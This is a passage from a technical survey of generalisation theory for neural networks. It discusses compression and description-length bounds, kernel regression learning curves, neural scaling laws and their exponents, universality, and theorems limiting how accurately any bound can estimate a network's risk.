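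Rounding the weights does not compress a large model enough to give a useful bound. A billion weights at four bits each take up four billion bits. With two billion training tokens, treated for simplicity as independent, the penalty is about 18 bits per token, which exceeds the 15.6-bit loss of a uniform guess. *Requential Coding* (2026) gets much shorter descriptions by encoding a student model trained on self-generated data. With the training data held at two billion tokens, its bounds improved as the models grew, as did the test loss. Idealised bounds from four-bit rounding were competitive only for small models trained on unusually large amounts of data. Earlier work had suggested the same trend with size, but relied on an unproven heuristic. The precision of the new bounds depends on billions of tokens and a special way of producing the model, and the bounds apply to the student, not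 to an ordinarily trained model.

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal do not modify the model. They use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the model's internal activity as a short list of active features from a large dictionary. The penalty in their bound depends on how many dictionary features are ever active, around 10,000, rather than on the number of weights. For GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2B, the bound becomes non-vacuous with about 50,000 evaluation samples, which must be new to the model. They concede that applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to these samples would give a tighter number, but keep the looser bound for its "structural insight". The bound is therefore a weaker guarantee than a test on the same data. Its value depends on whether the active features are the reason the model generalises, which the bound does not establish.

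Generalisation bounds can even be computed when the thing learned is a sentence. In *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025) searched for an instruction that would make a language model detect hate speech, using at most 160 labelled examples per instruction. Their prior was the probability that a language model would write the instruction. When they first gave that model a description of the task, the search produced "Is this hate speech?", with a bound of 46.8% and a test error of 11.2%. Without the description, the chosen instruction was less probable and its bound was 88.2%. Almost all the precision comes from what the prior model had already learned about language.

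Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) rely even more heavily on prior knowledge in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. In this kind of training, a language model attempts problems and receives a reward whenever a program can confirm its answer. They take the model before this training as given, so they only need to describe the change to its weights. They first train a teacher of unrestricted size. Then they train a student to imitate it using TinyLoRA, a method in which fixed random matrices spread as little as one adjustable number over whole layers, and round the result. The penalty depends only on the student's final size, so the teacher's size doesn't add to it.

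A language model picks its tokens at random, which adds a second source of chance. Zhu and colleagues rewrite each answer as a fixed function of the problem, the model and random noise that does not depend on the model, so they can treat the noise like part of the data. The student models kept 84–97% of their teachers' performance and were on average 14,796 times more compressible. In mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was within 6–11% of the measured accuracy and exceeded the base model's by 9–51%.

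These guarantees are among the most useful available for large models, but they cover only the last stage of learning. They show that a small adjustment made on the training problems will carry over to new problems of the same kind. They do not explain why the base model was already so close to solving those problems. The proof also requires the base model to be fixed independently of the training problems, a condition that would fail if its earlier training had included them.

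### Bounds for networks left as they are

Most of the tight bounds above apply to a compressed or specially trained network, while people use the original. Bazinet and colleagues connect the two through a surrogate, a simpler model h that has a good bound of its own. The original network f can make a mistake only if h makes one or the two disagree, so

risk of f ≤ risk of h + P(f and h disagree)

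Unlabelled data are enough to estimate the disagreement. The method works for any network f, and Bazinet and colleagues apply it to image classifiers and to language models that classify product reviews.

The surrogate has to be nearly as accurate as the original. The rate at which the two disagree is at least the difference between their risks, so the right-hand side is at least twice the risk of h minus the risk of f. The compressed CIFAR-10 network with the 58.2% bound probably had a risk of at least 32%, as a calculation below suggests, while the Inception network's was about 11%. The two would then disagree on at least 21% of images, and the best error bound the surrogate method could give for the Inception network would be 79%, not much below the 90% error rate of guessing.

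Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Parameter Space*, use the network's own internal representation, the list of numbers that it computes for each image just before choosing a label. A nearest-neighbour classifier labels a new image by a vote among the training images with the most similar lists. They split the training data into five parts, retrain the network with one part left out, and add up three quantities:

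- the nearest-neighbour classifier's error on the part left out
- how often that classifier disagrees with the retrained network
- how often the retrained network disagrees with the final one on unlabelled images

Each includes a margin for chance. The total for a ResNet-18, a standard image network, was within 8.0 percentage points of the test error on CIFAR-10. The guarantee for the larger ResNet-50 was 12.4%.

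The first quantity was the largest, which suggests that generalisation depends mainly on whether the network places images of the same class close together. In support of this, when the researchers destroyed that grouping during training, the network still fitted all its training data but no longer generalised.

The numerical precision comes from the 10,000 labelled images in the part left out, which the retrained network has never seen. One could measure that network's error on them directly, to within about 1.4 points, and replace the first two quantities with a single one that is usually smaller. Using nearest neighbours instead makes the bound looser but more informative, much as with the sparse autoencoder.

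### What makes up a compression bound

Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, examined what determines the values of Lotfi and colleagues' compression bounds. They computed the compressed network's training error and the divergence separately for training sets of increasing size. The training error was large and rose towards the compressed network's test error as the data grew, while the divergence hardly changed on either MNIST or CIFAR-10. They concluded that a bound of this kind measures how good the compression scheme is, and does not show why the original network, which has almost no training error, generalises.

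The published figures fit this account. On CIFAR-10, the compressed network's 1.2-kilobyte description gives a penalty of about 26 percentage points, so the error bound of 58.2% implies that the network mislabelled about 32% of its training images. Training error makes up a larger share of the ImageNet bound, which was about 94%. The compressed network took up 46.3 kilobytes, for a penalty of about 32 points, so more than 60 points must have come from training error.

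A defender can reply that the training error is high by choice. A longer description would lower the error but raise the penalty, and the researchers picked the length that gave the smallest total. It is also a real discovery that 10,000 bits are enough to label 68% of the CIFAR-10 training images correctly, when guessing gets 10% and the labels themselves take up 166,000 bits. Most of what the network learned has a short description. But Wilson's reply that compressed networks often perform nearly as well as the originals does not hold here, because an ordinary network has a risk of about 11%. The bound does not explain the ordinary network's advantage over the compressed one.

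The divergence is flat because a list of 3,500 numbers with seven possible values never needs more than about 9,800 bits, however many images there are. Zhang and Louis fixed the length of the list along each curve, at 3,500 or 10,000 for CIFAR-10, whereas the original method adjusts it to suit the problem. That method used 1,000 numbers for MNIST, 3,500 for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for CIFAR-100, giving descriptions of 0.4, 1.2 and 4.1 kilobytes. So the description length does reflect how hard a dataset is when the method can adjust the length of the list.

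This answers only half of the objection. If the description length stays constant, the penalty falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of examples on every dataset, from 53 points at 12,500 images to 26 at 50,000. Real test error, however, falls quickly on MNIST and slowly on CIFAR-10. A fairer test would choose the description length separately for each amount of data and check whether the bounds then follow the real error curves. Zhang and Louis themselves prefer a bound based on how often random weights fit the data, which they found does follow those curves.

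### What a tight number explains

A description-length bound supports the claim that a network will do well on new data if it fits its training data and has a short description. This explains why such a network generalises and why the number of weights is a poor guide. It does not explain why training finds networks with short descriptions. Wilson offers the argument about the share of good solutions, but says it is an open question why larger networks have the stronger preference. The converse of the claim also does not hold. Lotfi and colleagues do not claim that a network which resists compression will generalise badly, and failure to compress a network may only mean that nobody has found the right scheme.

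A bound's tightness alone does not show how much it explains. The 16.6% bound for CIFAR-10 is much tighter than the 58.2% bound but explains less, because it comes from held-back labels. It is useful to compare a bound with what a plain test on the same labelled data would give. If the test would do better, the bound is useful only if its separate terms help explain generalisation, and those terms need their own experiments, like the one that destroyed the grouping of classes.

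These bounds are also hard to place on a scale from precision to generality. The description-length formula uses only the training error, the file size, the number of examples and the confidence level, so by the standard of Dziugaite and colleagues it appears to depend on very little detail. But the file size comes from a long search that uses the architecture, the training data and the final weights, so counting it as one variable hides most of the information the bound uses.

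## The case for predicting averages from a few statistics

A generalisation bound has to hold for unlucky training sets as well as typical ones. A theory that predicts only the error of a typical training run may be much more accurate. Physicists treat gases this way. The pressure in a container results from the motion of countless molecules, but the ideal gas law predicts it well from the volume, temperature and amount of gas.

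Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that a theory of this type is emerging for neural networks. They call it learning mechanics.

### Learning mechanics

Learning mechanics would describe how a network trains, what it represents internally and how well it performs, mostly through totals and averages such as the test loss. Simon, Kunin and colleagues list seven requirements for it. Three are that it be fundamental, intuitive and useful, and the other four concern precision and detail. The theory should be mathematical, making unambiguous statements about quantities. It should be predictive, so that simple, repeatable measurements can check it. It should be comprehensive, but at a resolution that "sacrifices detail in favor of insight", because a map as detailed as the world would be useless. It should be humble, with explicit limits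 on where it applies. They expect it to fail for many small or specially constructed networks, and accept this in exchange for a simple account of the networks they care about.

Dziugaite and colleagues proposed a different trade. They would accept a less precise prediction if it needed less information. Learning mechanics gives up predicting some things, such as the value of each weight, but its remaining predictions should match measurements closely.

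Predicting an average differs from searching for a classical bound, which covers every distribution and every function a network can represent. In *Universal mean-field upper bound for the generalization gap of deep neural networks*, Ariosto, Pacelli and colleagues (2022) calculated an average for a network with N units in its last hidden layer, trained to predict a number from P examples. They estimate that the gap in squared error is at most about 2N/P times the error from always answering zero. With 500 units and 50,000 examples, the limit is 2% of that error. In their simulations of small, fully trained networks, the gap fell below this limit once there were about 10,000 examples.

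The calculation treats every layer except the last as fixed in advance, and its extension to fully trained networks is not rigorous. That extension can't hold for every target at practical sizes. In the random-label experiment, a network with a last layer of a few hundred units memorised 50,000 random labels and had a generalisation gap close to the maximum. An average-case result depends on which cases count as typical, and it gives no guarantee to a hospital whose network is unusually bad.

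### A formula for kernel regression

The theory of kernel regression is the best developed of those that predict averages precisely. Peter Sollich derived a formula for kernel regression's test error in 2001. Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks*, connected the formula to neural networks, and Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021), in *The Eigenlearning Framework*, simplified it.

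Kernel regression predicts a number y from an input x. A kernel K(x, x′) is a fixed function that measures how similar two inputs are, and the prediction for a new input is a weighted sum of its similarities to the n training inputs. The method chooses the weights that minimise the squared error on the training data plus a penalty on complicated functions. A number r, called the ridge, sets the strength of the penalty. A very wide network whose weights hardly move during training behaves like kernel regression. Its architecture determines the kernel, called the neural tangent kernel.

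Together, a kernel and a data distribution determine a list of functions φ₁, φ₂, … and numbers λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … that satisfy

average over x′ of K(x, x′) φᵢ(x′) = λᵢ φᵢ(x)

The functions are called eigenfunctions and the numbers eigenvalues. For points spread evenly around a circle and a kernel that depends only on distance, the eigenfunctions are waves, and with the usual kernels the lowest-frequency waves have the largest eigenvalues. The true relation between x and y, called the target, is a weighted sum v₁φ₁(x) + v₂φ₂(x) + … with coefficients vᵢ. The labels may contain random noise with variance σ².

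To predict the test error, one first finds the positive number κ that solves

n = Σ λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ) + r/κ

This number falls as the training set grows. It fixes the learnability of each eigenfunction,

Lᵢ = λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ)

which is the share of that component of the target that the prediction recovers on average. Learnability is near 1 if λᵢ is much larger than κ, and near 0 if λᵢ is much smaller. The mean squared error on new data, averaged over training sets, is then

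E = F × ( Σ (1 − Lᵢ)² vᵢ² + σ² ), with F = n / (n − Σ Lᵢ²)

The term in brackets is the sum of the noise and the parts of the target that the prediction misses. The factor F is greater than 1 and accounts for overfitting, where the model fits chance patterns in the training set. The training error is E × (r/(nκ))², so the theory also predicts the generalisation gap, though for squared error rather than the probability of a wrong label.

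Suppose ten eigenvalues equal 1, another thousand equal 0.001, and there are 100 examples with no ridge and no noise. The first equation gives κ ≈ 0.0101. Each large component then has a learnability of 0.99, each small one has a learnability of 0.09, and F is 1.22. Take a target whose square averages 1. If it consists only of large components, the predicted error is about 0.0001. If it consists only of small ones, the predicted error is 1.01, slightly worse than always predicting zero.

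The learnabilities in this example add up to 100, which is the number of training examples, n. Simon, Dickens and colleagues proved that the sum always equals n when there is no ridge. A kernel that becomes better at learning some functions must therefore become worse at learning others. How well it works on a given target depends on whether the target's large coefficients are on eigenfunctions with large eigenvalues.

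### What the formula keeps and what it drops

The formula describes the data only by the eigenvalues, the squared coefficients of the target and the noise level. It does not include the number of dimensions, the number of weights in the network, the particular examples drawn or the shapes of the eigenfunctions. If a problem about images and one about sound had the same eigenvalues, coefficients and noise, the formula would give the same error for both.

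Unlike the VC dimension, these quantities distinguish true labels from random ones. Random labels are pure noise, so every vᵢ is zero and the predicted error is F × σ², which is higher than the error from always answering zero.

The derivation is not rigorous, because it assumes that replacing the eigenfunctions' values on the data with independent Gaussian random numbers of the same variance does not change the test error. *A non-asymptotic theory of Kernel Ridge Regression* (2024) analyses the same error for finite training sets, not just in the limit of infinitely many examples.

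Simon, Dickens and colleagues compared the formula's predictions with results from kernel regression and from trained networks with four hidden layers of 500 units. They used three artificial problems and two-class versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10, and found good agreement in every case. In one experiment they reduced the width to 20 units, and the predictions still matched. They did not run large experiments, partly because big kernel matrices require a lot of computation, but they cite excellent agreement in other researchers' tests on CIFAR-100 with kernels taken from ResNets.

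Within its scope, the formula is precise and uses far less information than a complete record of training. It still requires two long lists of numbers, and it can be simplified further only if those lists follow a pattern.

### Scaling laws

*Renormalization group for deep neural networks* (Peraza Coppola, Helias and Ringel, 2025) notes that the eigenvalues fall off as a power law for many real datasets and kernels. Researchers commonly assume the same of the target's coefficients. Suppose that the eigenvalues λᵢ are proportional to i^(−a) and the squared coefficients vᵢ² to i^(−(1+b)), with b < 2a, no noise and no ridge. Kernel regression then learns roughly the first n components, and the test error is about the sum of vᵢ² over the rest, which shrinks in proportion to n^(−b). The exponent a affects only the constant in front, so a theory of the rate can omit it.

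Large neural networks show similar regularities. For a language model with N parameters, trained on D tokens, the test loss closely follows

loss = L₀ + A/N^p + B/D^q

where L₀ is the loss that no model can avoid. This is a scaling law. The same form fits many families of models, but researchers have to fit the five constants to a series of training runs for each family. Large language models usually see most of their training data only once, so their training and test losses are nearly equal. The law therefore predicts the loss itself, and has little to do with the gap.

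The fitted constants can be uncertain. *Neural Scaling Universality* (Liu and Gore, 2026) reports that for Chinchilla, a family of models from DeepMind, the original study gave q = 0.28 and a later refit gave 0.37. With a hundred times as much data, the last term would fall to 28% of its value under the first estimate and to 18% under the second.

### Exponents from statistics of the data

A theory that calculated the exponents from the data would have fewer constants to fit. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) do this in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* for language models limited by the amount of data, using two measurements of the text. The first is how quickly the correlation between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them. They find that the correlation falls roughly as n^−β. The second is how quickly the next token becomes more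 predictable with more preceding text. With n tokens of context, the remaining uncertainty about the next token exceeds its final value by an amount that falls as n^−γ.

In a sample of P tokens, random fluctuations in the measured correlations have a size of about 1/√P. A model can detect a correlation only if it exceeds this noise, so it can use context up to a distance n* at which n*^−β ≈ 1/√P. That gives n* ≈ P^(1/(2β)). If the model makes good use of everything within that distance, its excess loss is about n*^−γ, and therefore

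excess loss ∝ P^(−γ/(2β))

For TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by language models, Cagnetta and colleagues measured γ = 0.325 and β = 0.88, giving a predicted exponent of 0.185 ± 0.013. For WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent was 0.141 ± 0.025. They then trained GPT-2-style transformers on different amounts of each text and measured the exponent. On WikiText, the 95% interval from a fit to all eight data points overlapped the predicted range. On TinyStories, the intervals overlapped for fits to as many as ten of the first twelve points.

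This is a strong result for a formula with no constants adjusted to the learning curve, but the formula is less precise in practice than it appears from the exponents. Halving the excess loss on WikiText would take about 136 times as much data at the predicted exponent, but the range within one standard error is 65 to 390 times. The formula also leaves out the constant in front, so it predicts how fast the loss falls but not its level.

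The inputs also depend partly on trained models. Cagnetta and colleagues estimated γ from the models' losses because direct counting is impossible for long contexts. The estimate was much the same for several architectures, which supports treating γ as a property of the data. On WikiText, the correlations follow one power law at short distances and another at long ones. The team used the short range because their models' usable context fell within it. That context was a few tens of tokens, whereas current models handle more than 100,000.

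*Effective Frontiers* (2026) derives a different exponent, (α − 1)/α, by assuming that the k-th most common pattern in the data occurs with a frequency proportional to k^−α. D examples then cover patterns up to about k = D^(1/α), and the total frequency of the uncovered patterns falls in proportion to D^(−(α − 1)/α). For five values of α between 1.3 and 2.1, the predicted exponents differed from the measured ones by 0.015 on average. All five predictions were too low, which suggests a small systematic error.

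### Universality

Physicists call it universality when different systems obey the same large-scale law. Near a critical point, for example, quite different materials share the same exponents. The renormalisation group, a method for calculating how a system behaves at coarser and coarser scales, explains why. The effects of most microscopic details, which physicists call irrelevant, shrink at each step, so only a few relevant details still matter at large scales.

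If learning works like this, a theory can drop details without losing precision, at least for large-scale quantities. This also partly answers the question of who decides which details are irrelevant, because theorists can calculate which ones are. Peraza Coppola and colleagues did this for networks close to the infinite-width limit, with power-law data. They added a small disturbance that could represent finite width or a change in the loss function. In the class of models they studied, the learning curve approached that of the undisturbed network as the training set grew. The result does not hold if the target's coefficients fall off too slowly.

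Two other papers find the same pattern in other settings. *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model* (2026) shows that when power-law data pass through a layer of random weights and a nonlinear function, the output keeps exactly the same exponent. *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) reports that the loss curves of transformers of different sizes fall onto a single curve after a simple rescaling, if each model trains for the same multiple of its best training time.

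Liu and Gore make the strongest claim of universality. They argue that the scaling exponents of language models hardly depend on the data, and that data and architecture change only the coefficients. In their account, the loss from limited training falls in inverse proportion to the cube root of training time because of softmax, the function that turns a model's scores into probabilities. The losses from limited width and limited depth fall in inverse proportion to width and depth. Width matters because the model stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features interfere with each other, and depth matters because the layers average out each other's errors.

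This formula fits the Pythia, Chinchilla and Farseer models well with its exponents held fixed. But it also fits well with free exponents, the Pythia models cover a narrow range of sizes, and the Chinchilla fit excludes the runs with the least data. Fixed exponents are therefore possible, but the evidence doesn't rule out modest variation.

This seems to contradict Cagnetta and colleagues, whose exponents of 0.185 and 0.141 differ from each other and are well below one third. The two groups may be describing different regimes. Liu and Gore consider models that see each token once and stop training before they have learned everything they could, while Cagnetta and colleagues make the amount of data the only limit. Training one architecture in a single pass over texts with clearly different values of γ/(2β) would be a fairer comparison. Until someone resolves this, universality is a reason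 to expect that some details don't matter, but there is no agreed list of which ones.

### Infinite width and learned features

The kernel formula describes neural networks exactly only at infinite width. Simon, Kunin and colleagues address this limitation with the Discretization Hypothesis, which holds that a finite network approximates an infinite one, much as a simulation on a grid approximates a continuous fluid. The good agreement at a width of 20 supports this, as does the practice of tuning the learning rate on a narrow network and reusing it, with suitable scaling, on a wide one. They say that a general benefit of finite size that one could not get in any other way would refute the hypothesis. Nobody has yet proved the hypothesis or made it precise.

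There is also more than one infinite-width limit. If the network's last-layer weights shrink in proportion to one over the square root of the width, its internal features stay almost fixed and training amounts to kernel regression. If they shrink in proportion to one over the width, the features change during training. Most practical networks learn features, so the kernel regression formula, which is the easiest to use, describes the less realistic limit. Simon, Kunin and colleagues accept that this formula often overestimates how much data a network needs. *Spectral Reach* (2026) adds that realistic training continually reshapes the kernel, and that measurements are needed to tell how far this alters the predicted scaling.

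Part of the theory also seems to hold for networks that learn features. In *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics*, Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025) trained three-layer networks of this kind on a range of polynomial targets. The training time for each target was nearly proportional to 1/√λ, where λ is the eigenvalue that their kernel theory assigns to the polynomial. The eigenvalues therefore predicted the order in which the networks learned different functions, which is a weaker result than predicting the networks' test error.

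*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (Turnbull and Simon, 2026) applies the kernel formula to in-context learning, in which a model infers a new task from examples in its input. Each task was a linear rule, and the training data came from a fixed pool of rules. The formula predicts that, as the number of training samples grows, kernel regression first learns the average rule, then becomes good at inferring rules it has never seen, and finally gets worse at this as it memorises the pool. With 16 rules in the pool, the predictions closely matched experiments with up to 50,000 training samples. The predictions extend to a trillion samples, and most of the final stage lies beyond the range tested.

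They also trained transformers, which do learn features. The theory implies that memorisation depends on fine statistical details of the pool, beyond its mean and covariance. When they removed those details without changing the number of rules, the transformers took much longer to memorise. This is good evidence that the theory identifies the right statistics for this task. It doesn't show that the formula gives the right error for transformers, and the task is far simpler than language. Simon also co-wrote the learning-mechanics paper and both kernel papers discussed above, so tests by other groups would be especially useful.

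### The cost of measuring the data

A formula that needs the eigenvalues is of little use to someone who can't measure them. *On Kernel Eigen-alignments of KRR* (2026) notes that the true eigenvalues and eigenfunctions are inaccessible, and that sample estimates of the largest eigenvalues are known to be inconsistent, meaning they need not approach the true values as the sample grows.

Karkada and colleagues approximate a kernel's eigenfunctions and eigenvalues without computing them from a kernel matrix. They start from the covariance matrix of the data, which records how each pair of pixels varies together. The data's main directions of variation have variances s₁, s₂, …, and zᵢ is an image's position along direction i. They propose that the eigenfunctions are approximately polynomials in these positions, and that each eigenvalue is a product of the corresponding variances and a coefficient.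 For example, the polynomial with leading term z₁²z₂ has the eigenvalue c₃s₁²s₂, where c₃ depends on the kernel, the degree and the typical overall size of the inputs. Simple functions of the directions with the most variation therefore have the largest eigenvalues.

They used these eigenvalues and an estimate of the target's coefficients to predict the learning curves of kernel regression on CIFAR-5m (a much larger relative of CIFAR-10), photographs of house numbers and ImageNet. The method needs data that look roughly Gaussian, and it works better on complicated images than on simple ones. The predictions become less accurate from CIFAR to house numbers, handwritten digits and tabular data, in that order. They present the approximation as a claim that can fail in any given setting and report the conditions that break it, which comes close to meeting the requirement of humility.

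Whether these statistics count as few is debatable. For images of 3,072 numbers each, the covariance matrix has about 4.7 million distinct entries, and estimating the target's coefficients takes labelled data. Someone who wants the error of just one trained model could use those labels as a test set instead. The theory's advantage is that it can reuse one set of measurements for many kernels and every training-set size.

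Once a kernel model has been trained, its training error provides an easier way to estimate its test error. If the ridge is not zero, the formula for the training error implies that the test error equals the training error multiplied by (nκ/r)². This calculation needs neither the eigenvalues nor any new labels, because one can estimate κ from the training inputs.

### Constants fitted afresh

Scaling laws face a different objection, because an engineer who changes the dataset or architecture may have to refit the constants. Zhao warns that such a law may summarise behaviour without fully explaining what causes it. By the standard of Dziugaite and colleagues, the results of the fitting runs are also inputs to the law, so it uses more information than appears in its short formula.

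The usual reply is that the law is fitted to small runs and then predicts a large one. If a law fitted to small models correctly predicts the loss of a model trained with a hundred times as much compute, it has passed a real test, even if its constants apply only to that model family. Formulas for the exponent, such as γ/(2β), would leave less to fit. Simon, Kunin and colleagues nevertheless list predicting exponents in advance as an open problem, and say that no existing framework does it reliably across realistic settings.

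Even if the exponents were known, the coefficients would still have to be determined. According to Liu and Gore, the best number of training tokens per parameter is the cube of the ratio between the data coefficient and the model-size coefficient, so a 10% error in that ratio changes the recommended number by about a third. The best ratio of width to depth also depends on coefficients, but precision matters less there. Liu and Gore estimate an optimum of about 64 for the Chinchilla models, but any ratio from 20 to 180 raises the reducible part of the loss by less than 5%.

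## Whether the trade-off is forced

Every precise prediction described so far requires either computation or measurements of the data. Better mathematics might remove these requirements, or some of them might be unavoidable. Biologists and philosophers of science have argued over a similar question since the 1960s.

### Trade-offs in model building

In 1966 the population biologist Richard Levins argued that no model of a complex system can maximise generality, realism and precision at once. A modeller who forecasts next year's catch of one fish species gives up generality. One who uses a pair of simple equations for all predators and their prey gives up realism, because the equations leave out age, season and place. Levins preferred to give up precision and use models that predict only whether a population will rise or fall. Dziugaite and colleagues made much the same choice for deep learning.

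Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober replied in 1993 that the trade-off is not logically necessary. If a modeller adds a new factor to an equation, the old equation becomes the special case in which that factor is zero. The new model is more general and more realistic, and once somebody has measured its constants, its predictions are just as exact.

In 2009 John Matthewson and Michael Weisberg distinguished several meanings of "trade-off". In a strict trade-off, any gain in one virtue brings a loss in the other. A weaker claim is that the two cannot both increase at once. The weakest, which they named after Levins, is that the two cannot both be at their maximum. They also distinguished generality over all possible systems from generality over the systems that exist. A more exact description rules out some possible systems but may still fit every actual one.

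Theories of generalisation do not face a strict trade-off, because some can be made more precise without becoming less general. Hanneke and Kontorovich did this when they removed a logarithmic factor from the margin bound. It is harder to say whether there is a limit to how precise and general a theory can be at once, and whether such a limit would apply only to all conceivable data or also to the data people actually have.

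### What the training data can reveal

Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, proved that there is a joint limit over all conceivable data. They treat a theory as an estimator, a rule that takes the training data S and the trained function h and returns an estimate E(h, S) of the risk R(h). A class of functions is estimable to accuracy ε if one estimator satisfies

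|E(h, S) − R(h)| < ε

with high probability for every learning algorithm and every distribution that some function in the class labels perfectly. A generalisation bound that was always close to the true risk would be such an estimator. Conversely, adding ε to the output of such an estimator would give a bound that is always close. Proving that no estimator exists therefore proves that no such bound exists.

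For a class with VC dimension d and n training examples, where n is at most d/2, no estimator is accurate to better than about

(d − n) / 4d

This is 12.5 percentage points when n is half of d, and it approaches 25 points as n becomes small compared with d.

The proof compares two algorithms that the estimator cannot distinguish. For example, a network might be able to fit any labelling of 100,000 photographs as "animal" or "vehicle". A coin toss decides each photograph's label, and training uses 50,000 of the photographs. The first algorithm happens to have the complete labelling stored, and returns it whenever it agrees with the training data, so its risk is zero. The second algorithm picks at random from all the labellings that agree with the training data. It gets about half of the unseen photographs wrong, so its risk over all 100,000 is about 25%.

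The estimator receives the training data and a labelling that fits them. Since the true labelling was itself random, the first algorithm's output is exactly as random as the second's, so nothing in the estimator's input distinguishes the two cases. An estimate of 12.5% is wrong by 12.5 points in both, and moving it closer to one answer moves it further from the other. For any estimator, there is therefore at least one case in which it is wrong by at least 12.5 points about half the time or more.

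New labelled photographs would show how well the network generalises, but the estimator is not given any. Gastpar and colleagues argue that the theorem covers most of the well-known bounds, including those based on VC dimension, Rademacher complexity, weight norms and margins, and PAC-Bayes bounds with a fixed prior. They acknowledge that other researchers may disagree about which bounds it covers or whether a bound needs to be tight everywhere.

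The weak point of this argument is the first algorithm, which contains the answers before it receives any data, unlike any algorithm used to train networks in practice. If the estimator were told which algorithm produced the function, it could rely on the training error whenever that algorithm always returns the same labelling, because the training error is then an unbiased estimate of the error on new data. This suggests giving the estimator a full description of the algorithm.

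### Parity functions

Knowing the algorithm helps, but it leads to a second conflict. If an algorithm learns some tasks well, we cannot, in general, estimate its risk well on all tasks, and parity functions illustrate why.

A parity function outputs 1 if a fixed set of positions in a string of bits contains an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the strings have three bits and there are two training examples, 100 with the label 1 and 010 with the label 0. The set must then include the first position and exclude the second. The data don't determine whether it includes the third, because both strings have a zero there. Two parity functions therefore fit the data, one using only the first position and the other using the first and third.

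These two functions agree on every string that ends in 0 and disagree on every string that ends in 1. More generally, any two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all strings. So if the true rule and the function the algorithm returns are both parity functions, the risk is either 0 or 1/2.

Take an algorithm that prefers functions that ignore the third bit. On these data it returns the function that depends only on the first bit. If the true rule also ignores the third bit, the algorithm has learned it perfectly. Otherwise its risk is 1/2. Even with full knowledge of the algorithm, including which function it will return, an estimator cannot distinguish the two cases, because the two training examples are the same in both. An estimate of 1/4 is off by 1/4 in either case, and any other estimate has a larger error in one of them.

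Longer strings do not remove the problem. Each example gives one equation about which positions belong to the set, so fewer examples than bits can never determine the whole set. Gastpar and colleagues studied algorithms with a preference of this type for a limited family of parity functions. If such an algorithm is deterministic and has at least six examples but fewer examples than bits, every estimator has, on some parity function, a more than 32% chance of being off by at least 25 percentage points. They also analysed a version with 11 possible labels, close to the ten of CIFAR-10. In that version the risk is either 0 or about 91%, and every estimator has, for some rules, a more than 40% chance of being off by at least 45 points. For comparison, choosing between the two possible values by coin toss would be wrong 50% of the time.

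The general theorem makes the exchange rate explicit. Suppose that no algorithm can reliably get its error below α across a whole collection of tasks, but that one algorithm gets it down to ε on some of them. Then its risk across the collection cannot, in general, be estimated to better than

(α − ε) / 2

If α is 50%, an algorithm with no error on its favoured tasks has a limit of 25 points, while one with an error of 30% on them has a limit of 10. Along this line, each two-point reduction in error on those tasks lowers the accuracy of the estimate by one point, while an algorithm that learns nothing is easy to assess.

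The theorem also requires that training sets from tasks the algorithm learns often look like training sets from tasks it fails on. They are identical in the parity example, but they need not be in real data such as photographs. Networks take longer to fit random labels than true ones, and networks fitted to random labels are much harder to compress, so an estimator can distinguish the two cases from the training run alone. The theorem's limit weakens as the difference becomes easier to detect.

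Learning parity functions is also an artificial task. Ordinary networks can represent these functions, and gradient descent can provably learn some of them with certain specially designed architectures, so the result applies to at least some neural networks. The theorem does not address whether anything similar happens with photographs or text, which depends on those data.

### Which algorithms allow tight bounds

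In a later paper, *Which Algorithms Have Tight Generalization Bounds?*, Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2025) looked for the property that determines whether an algorithm has a tight bound. They fixed a family of distributions and asked how well an estimator can do on average over the family.

One new theorem concerns algorithms that return a function from some favoured set whenever a member of that set fits the data. In any class of large VC dimension d, there is a favoured set and a matching family of distributions for which every estimator is off by at least 1/4 with probability at least 1/6. The theorem applies only when there are at most √d/10 training examples. For the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, d must therefore be at least 250 billion, which is thousands of times the upper bounds on the VC dimension of Dziugaite and Roy's digit classifiers. Gastpar and colleagues (2025) list the case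 of between √d and d training examples as an open problem.

They also proved that if removing several training examples hardly changes an algorithm's risk, a tight bound exists for that algorithm on that family. This is plausible because an engineer could hold back a few examples, train on the rest and measure the error on the ones held back. That error would be close to the error of the network trained on everything. Algorithms with the kind of preference that makes them unstable have no such bound.

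The paper connects both results to the conditional variance of the loss, which measures how much the risk can still vary once the training set is known. In the three-bit example, the risk is 0 or 1/2 with equal probability, so its standard deviation is 1/4, which equals the unavoidable error of the estimate. If the training set nearly determines the risk, a good estimator exists, although it may be hard to find or compute.

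### Bounds that grow with more data

The theorems of Gastpar and colleagues concern every possible estimator. An earlier result by Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, concerns only uniform convergence, the method of proof behind most bounds for neural networks. Uniform convergence means that the training error is close to the risk for every function in some set at once. The VC bound applies it to every function a network can represent. After the random-label experiment, researchers used smaller sets, for example networks whose weights stay close to their starting values.

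Nagarajan and Kolter found that some of the resulting bounds get worse with more data. They trained networks of five layers, each 1,024 units wide, on different amounts of MNIST data, using one image per training step. They stopped training when the networks labelled 99% of the training images correctly by a fixed margin. With m training images, the test error fell roughly as m^−0.43, while two well-known bounds grew at least as fast as m^0.68. Ten times as much data cut the test error to about 37% of its former value but made the bounds almost five times larger. The bounds grew because the weights moved further from their starting values when there was more data to fit. A bound based on the number of parameters does shrink with more data, in proportion to 1/√m. The newer bounds behaved better when each training step used more images.

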